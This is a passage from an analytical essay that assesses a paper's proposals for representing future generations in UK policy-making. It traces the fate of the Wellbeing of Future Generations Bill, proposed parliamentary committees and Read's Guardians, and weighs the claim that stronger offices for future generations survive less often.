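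The Lords passed Lord Bird's Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill on 4 February 2022, but it stalled in the Commons. He reintroduced it in July 2022, and it has not become law. Private members' bills rarely do, so its failure is only weak evidence that MPs opposed the idea.

Ministers mainly objected that Britain did not need the bill. In 2021 the Attorney General's office told members of the APPG who had written to it that existing mechanisms were sufficient, and emphasised the government's climate policies. Supporters had a good answer, at least about risks other than climate change. The Liberal Democrat MP Wera Hobhouse told the Commons in May 2021 that the bill would require a national risk assessment looking 25 years ahead after every general election. By Hilton's account, the government's own assessment looked only two years ahead at the time. Hobhouse argued that Covid had shown that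 preventing crises was even more important than managing them.

By then the secretariat was losing some enthusiasm. Brian and Hilton suggested that the group might spend less effort on the bill as it stood and look for smaller changes that would move the country in the same direction.

### An expert advisory panel

Jones and colleagues also wanted research institutes and think tanks to form a panel to advise the government. They named six possible members, including CSER and the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre that studied existential risk. Ministers would need to do little beyond being willing to listen. The panel could later become a public body at arm's length from government, like the Committee on Radioactive Waste Management.

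The institutes do not seem to have formed such a panel. The Future of Humanity Institute, which the authors had also suggested as a possible supporter of the APPG, closed in April 2024.

A looser network has done some of the work proposed for the panel. In June 2021 researchers and campaigners, including Hilton, published *Future Proof*, a report on Britain's resilience to extreme risks. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, then drew on the report's ideas in its campaigning. Brian and Hilton also report that Penny Mordaunt, then a Cabinet Office minister, mentioned CSER and the Future of Humanity Institute when launching a consultation on national resilience. So these experts got a hearing without a panel, but they lacked the "mandate to influence policy" that the paper had called for, and it is hard to see how they could have acquired one without the government's help.

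### Rights in a British Bill of Rights

Jones and colleagues recommended including the rights of future generations in the British Bill of Rights that the Conservative government was then considering, because politicians find laws about rights difficult to repeal. They argued that repeal might become practically impossible if such rights became an established part of the British constitution. They left the content and wording of the rights to later research.

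The government introduced a Bill of Rights Bill in June 2022 to replace the Human Rights Act 1998. The bill contained no rights for future generations, and ministers abandoned it a year later.

This partly supports the paper's reasoning, since Conservative politicians had talked for years about replacing the Human Rights Act and failed when they tried. But many living people rely on the Act and defend it, including lawyers who use it in court. Rights for people who do not exist yet would have fewer defenders, so a future government might find those rights easier to remove.

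### A joint committee

In the longer term, the authors wanted a joint committee, which they call a "Select Committee" in the paper's highlights. It would check every government bill against the rights and interests of future generations and investigate whether departments were considering those interests. They expected it to have more power than an APPG but to take longer to create.

They modelled their proposed committee for future generations on the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which examines every government bill for its compatibility with human rights. That committee can compare a bill with rights already written into law and treaties, but a committee for future generations would have no equivalent text unless Parliament also adopted the rights that the paper recommends. Without one, its members could easily disagree along party lines about whether, for example, more public borrowing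 helps or harms people born in 2100.

Jones and colleagues suggested a sub-committee of the Energy and Climate Change select committee as an alternative. But the government had already merged the Department of Energy and Climate Change into another department in 2016, as they note earlier in the paper.

The idea of a committee returned in 2024 with much more senior support. The Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the Commons select committees, proposed a Committee for the Future in *Promoting national strategy* (2024). The new committee would hold ministers and officials to account for a national strategy and consider the interests of future generations, according to the Liaison Committee's news release, *Urgent reform of Whitehall culture required to improve strategic decision making* (2024). Unlike the paper's joint committee, it would belong to the Commons alone and would mainly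 examine strategy rather than every bill. In the School of International Futures' *Politicians, Future Generations and protecting Democracy*, one of the inquiry's advisers says the Liaison Committee also recommended assessing how policies affect different generations.

Keir Starmer's government rejected the new committee in April 2025. It was "not convinced" that Parliament required one, because existing select committees already examined their departments' strategic priorities, according to Beyond the Vote's *Promoting national strategy* (2025). This does not really answer the Liaison Committee's complaint that government thinking was divided into silos. Committees that each follow one department will tend to miss problems that fall between departments or that no department is responsible for. The government pointed to its new Mission Delivery Unit as a way to break down these divisions,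 but that unit works for ministers and cannot replace scrutiny by Parliament.

Bernard Jenkin, who chaired the Liaison Committee during the inquiry, called the refusal disappointing but predicted that the idea "will not go away" (Liaison Committee, 2025). He seems right so far, since politicians and campaigners met in the Commons on 17 March 2026 to press for the committee again (School of International Futures, *Why long term national strategy is mission critical for British democracy*, 2026). Their next attempt will be with a different prime minister, because Andy Burnham had replaced Starmer by September (Hansard Society, *Parliament Matters Bulletin*, 2026).

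### A mandate covering technology

Jones and colleagues wanted any new institution to have an explicit duty to consider existential risks from technology as well as environmental damage. They feared that a British institution would otherwise copy the environmental focus of most foreign ones.

The APPG largely met this condition while Hilton ran it. Its stated mission included ensuring that the government was "effectively addressing existential and catastrophic risks". The remit of the Lords committee on risk also went beyond pandemics and covered global dangers.

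Hilton noted in a December 2025 retrospective that the public National Risk Register still left out very unlikely disasters with enormous consequences, such as those involving supervolcanoes or AI. But the government discussed AI in its Chronic Risk Analysis and National Security Strategy, and was funding AI safety research. Hilton suspects that officials may also have identified some of the missing risks without publishing them.

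The government has therefore started to act on AI, one of the paper's four technologies, without creating any institution for future generations. This is not very surprising, because AI also threatens people who can vote today. The institutions the paper proposed would matter more for dangers that are unlikely to arrive for several decades.

### Mobilising civil society

The last recommendation was for charities, campaigners and other groups outside government to build cross-party support for the other proposals. Jones and colleagues say that all the successful institutions they studied began with significant support of this kind. Their own cases do not fully support this claim. Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures, which they count as a success, did little public outreach. Civil society helped create Hungary's commissioner, but the office lasted only four years.

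Lord Bird and *The Big Issue* have since run a campaign for the bill called Today for Tomorrow, with help from the APPG. In one week of January 2021, 66 MPs from eight parties met young supporters of the bill in five-minute sessions, and 16 parliamentarians then signed a letter asking the prime minister to introduce it. Brighton and Hove City Council unanimously backed the idea of such an Act that month, according to Brian and Hilton.

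These figures suggest wide sympathy, but attending a short meeting or adding a signature takes very little effort. Labour's record is a better test of commitment. The party promised a Future Generations Bill in its manifesto for the 2019 election, which it lost. After it won in 2024, its government turned down even a new Commons committee.

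## How has the paper been cited, and does its main argument hold?

Two later articles cite the paper, but only in passing. *Enfranchising the future* (Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey, 2019), a review of ways to represent future people in climate policy, lists it once among the studies that followed countries' experiments with institutions for this purpose. *Defining Future Generations* (Knudsen, Ahlqvist and Taylor, December 2023) cites it for the spread of these institutions and as one of several recent works on how to include future generations in democratic government. Neither article tests the paper's conclusions or uses its case studies as data. *Enhancing the legitimacy of offices for future generations*, by the political scientist Smith (2019), covers three of the same cases but does not cite the paper.

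Both citing articles make points that count against the paper, though neither presents them as criticisms of it. Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey leave Finland's committee out of their detailed review because they think it promotes future interests without representing future people. Singapore's centre already fit the paper's selection rule poorly. Without these two institutions, the paper's only long-lived weak institution would be Scotland's Futures Forum.

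Knudsen and colleagues complain that writers on this subject rarely say who "future generations" are. They asked 65 experts, mostly in futures research, what the term means in law-making. Of these, 57% chose future people whose lives our decisions will significantly affect, and 5% chose children and young people already alive. Others preferred people living within the next few decades or centuries. Jones and colleagues don't say how far ahead their proposed institutions should look, though a committee looking 30 years ahead would have very different priorities from one looking 300 years ahead.

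### The dilemma of power and survival

The paper's main argument starts from a pattern in its six cases. The Israeli and Hungarian commissioners could interfere with politicians' decisions, and neither office lasted in its original form beyond its first commissioner. The institutions that lasted, in Finland, Singapore and Scotland, could only study, advise and persuade. Jones and colleagues infer that politicians tend to reject an institution that gets "too much power, too early".

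Jones and colleagues also believe that protecting future people requires "massive, transformational change", which a weak institution can't bring about. Reformers therefore have to choose between proposals that would do enough and proposals that politicians would accept. Jones and colleagues choose the latter, concluding that a UK institution should begin by monitoring legislation, collecting research, advising the government and raising public awareness, without substantive powers, "at least initially".

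### Read's Guardians

This reasoning led them to reject a much bolder British proposal. In *Guardians of the Future* (2012), Read, a philosopher and former Green Party councillor, argued for a third house of Parliament to protect people not yet born. Read starts from the idea that a people exists over time, so if only the living have a say, one part of the people rules over the rest. Since future people cannot vote, Read proposes the nearest equivalent, a veto that others use on their behalf.

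The Guardians would be ordinary citizens, chosen by lot like a jury. Read rejects election because elected Guardians would be too much like existing politicians. The Guardians could veto new laws that threatened the basic needs and fundamental interests of future people, and force a review of existing laws that did so. Read also considers letting them initiate legislation. A small share of the upper house might have to flag a bill before the Guardians could examine it, and the Supreme Court could stop them from exceeding their remit.

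Read expects much of the benefit to come before any veto. A minister drafting an energy bill, for example, would probably consult the Guardians early to avoid spending a year on a bill they would block. Over time, politicians and civil servants would get used to asking how a policy would affect later generations.

Read draws the opposite lesson from Hungary to Jones and colleagues. Writing while the commissioner was still in office, Read thought the post was too weak because it had little hold over legislation. Jones and colleagues, writing after the post was downgraded, thought it had been too strong to last. Both judgements could be right, in which case giving such a post more power over legislation would also make it less likely to survive.

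Jones, O'Brien and Ryan reject the Guardians for two reasons. They say that institutions with vetoes "did not last long", and they share another writer's concerns about selection by lot, which they do not spell out. The evidence about vetoes is thin. Only Israel's commissioner had anything like a veto. Smith describes this power as a right to ask a Knesset committee for reasonable time to prepare an opinion, which could delay a bill. Shlomo Shoham, the only person to hold the post, said the commission rarely used it, and then only behind the scenes.

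None of the six cases therefore tests a real veto. Israel's experience still counts against Read's plan, because if a seldom-used power to delay bills annoyed the Knesset, a veto would presumably annoy Parliament much more. Guardians might be able to veto their own abolition, a possibility Jones and colleagues do not discuss, but Parliament would first have to agree to create them. Read did see the need to move gradually, starting with local Guardians and perhaps allowing a seven-year lead-in before the national body began work. This gradual approach is closer to Jones and colleagues' own strategy than their brief dismissal of Read's plan suggests.

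### Does the pattern hold?

The UK Sustainable Development Commission fits the pattern less well. It examined departments' plans for sustainable development and responded to government consultations, often disagreeing with official policy, but it could not block or delay anything. Jones and colleagues leave it out of their six cases because future generations were not its explicit mandate, but they note that the government removed it easily in 2010 because it had no independent basis in statute. FDSD's *Taking the longer view* (2010) records that the government withdrew its funding.

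| What the body could do | Closed or cut back | Survived |
|---|---|---|
| Delay bills or take legal action | Israel, Hungary | None |
| Make recommendations that public bodies must follow or explain | None | Wales |
| Study, advise or persuade | UK Sustainable Development Commission | Finland, Singapore, Scotland |

If power had nothing to do with survival and two of the paper's six institutions failed at random, they would be the two strongest one time in 15. Adding the Sustainable Development Commission makes three failures among seven bodies, and the chance that these would include both of the strongest is one in seven. The evidence is weaker than even these odds suggest, because the institutions are not random samples and the countries differ in many other ways.

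"Representation of Future Generations in United Kingdom Policy-Making" describes the Welsh commissioner's recommendations as binding, but public bodies can refuse them. If they were binding, Wales would count against the paper's main argument. The office has also worked in favourable political conditions, because Labour, which passed the Act that created it, led every Welsh government for the next decade.

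Sorting the seven bodies by who runs them fits the results about as well. Politicians or officials help to run the bodies in Finland, Singapore and Scotland, and all three have survived. Outside appointees ran the other four, and only the Welsh office has lasted. If the three failures were spread at random among the seven bodies, all three would fall in the second group about one time in nine. I would not rely on this explanation either, since it is easy to find a rule that fits once the results are known.

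Whether politicians mainly resent outsiders matters for the paper's recommendations. If they do, a joint committee of MPs and peers could safely have more power than Jones and colleagues want to give a new institution at first.

### Other reasons the offices failed

Each failure also has a local explanation. Israel's commission had a fixed term and was criticized for its cost. Smith adds that some religious politicians suspected Shoham of a secular bias and questioned the commissioner's authority to speak for people not yet born. Shoham recalled that criticism grew as the commission became better known. If so, publicity did at least as much harm as formal power, and an advisory body that publicized its work could meet the same hostility.

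Smith writes that Hungary's new constitution was meant to remove many of the checks on the state. The commissioner had also clashed with wealthy supporters of the government in prominent cases. But the office never used its power to suspend administrative decisions, partly because it had too few staff to sustain a fight.

A change of government may matter more than an office's powers, because new ministers have little reason to protect their predecessors' watchdogs. Fidesz inherited the Hungarian commissioner from its opponents, and the coalition that took office in Britain in 2010 inherited the Sustainable Development Commission from Labour.

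Legal protection helps an office survive but doesn't guarantee it. Israel's commission had a basis in statute and still closed. Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey point out that constitutional protection would make an office harder to abolish, but also harder to create. It would also weaken the office's claim to legitimacy, which rests partly on elected politicians' ability to revoke its powers.

Courts are a more serious exception to the dilemma. Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey describe a 1997 case in which Chile's Supreme Court struck down the approval of a $350 million logging project because it read a constitutional right to a clean environment as protecting future generations too. In 2015 a Dutch court ordered the government to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 25% by the end of 2020, and an appeal court upheld the order. These courts had power over governments and kept it, probably because so many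 living people depend on courts for other things. Britain could not simply copy them, since its courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament. But the dilemma may apply mainly to offices whose only purpose is to protect future people.

### Smith's explanation: a lack of legitimacy

Smith thinks offices for future generations are fragile because their democratic legitimacy is in doubt. These offices are unelected but try to constrain elected bodies. Future people cannot appoint, correct or defend the offices that speak for them. They will also disagree among themselves, so a single commissioner has to decide whose interests come first.

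Jones and colleagues accept part of this. They write that an institution's powers must be proportional to its perceived legitimacy, and that public support helps it last. They would keep its powers small, whereas Smith would try to increase its legitimacy.

Smith's method is public participation, especially through "mini-publics" such as citizens' assemblies. An office would choose a group of people by lot to reflect the population, let them question experts and each other, and then ask for their recommendations. Such a group might set the office's priorities or judge complaints. Smith argues that random selection makes it harder for vested interests to capture the group, and that discussion gives people time to think beyond their immediate concerns. Some Polish mayors have gone further and promised to carry out any recommendation that more than 80% of an assembly supports.

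The evidence for this remedy is limited. Smith acknowledges that researchers need to study more systematically how mini-publics think about the long term, and that a citizens' council advising Britain's health-care standards body had little influence. Hungary's commissioner dealt directly with the public through citizens' complaints and still lost the office, though Smith replies that one term was too short to build enough support. Wales also fits the theory poorly. Its commissioner consulted 1,300 people on an early strategic plan, but a decade after the Act few citizens knew much about it, yet the office survived. An office's survival may depend more on support among politicians than among voters.

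Voters do not seem especially afraid of strong institutions. The Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm surveyed people in Sweden, Brazil, India, Italy, Nigeria and the United States about ten possible institutions for future generations. Expert councils were among the more popular options, but so was allowing lawsuits against governments that fail to protect future people. A rule requiring legislators to debate the effects of new laws on future generations also did well, which is encouraging for the paper's proposal on Explanatory Notes. The survey did not include Britain, and people who approve of an institution in a questionnaire may not defend it against a hostile government.

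### What a weak institution can achieve

The case for starting small also depends on weak institutions doing some good while they last. The paper's own evidence for the impact of Finland's committee was weak. Hanretty and Koskimaa (2025), in *A More Future-Oriented Legislature*, tested this impact more directly by comparing how much Finnish MPs focused on the future in their speeches before, during and after their time on the committee. The effect was statistically significant but not large.

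Comparing each MP with their own earlier record is a good design, because MPs who already care about the future are probably more likely to join. But it measures what politicians say, and a speech about 2050 need not change a law or a budget. The result suggests that the committee has some effect, which is more than the paper could establish, but this falls far short of the transformation that Jones and colleagues think future people need.

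### The authors' reply

Jones and colleagues anticipate this objection. They admit that their proposals "may not be nearly enough", but argue that a small step is better than none and may provide a foundation for more radical change. In their conclusion, they say that politics "perhaps" makes irrevocable damage to future generations unavoidable.

A small step is better than none only if it doesn't take the place of a larger one. Jones and colleagues reject an annual Commons debate because they fear it would breed complacency, but they do not explain why an informal parliamentary group would be less likely to do the same.

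Wales offers some support for the idea that a smaller body can be the foundation for a bigger one. Before the 2015 Act, according to Smith, a Sustainable Futures Commissioner named Peter Davies led a national conversation called "The Wales We Want" and helped to develop the legislation. The present commissioner's post then replaced his. But sustainable development had been a principle of Welsh devolution from the beginning, and Welsh ministers wanted to legislate. Neither was true of Westminster, and the APPG lapsed in 2024 without a formal committee to take over its work.
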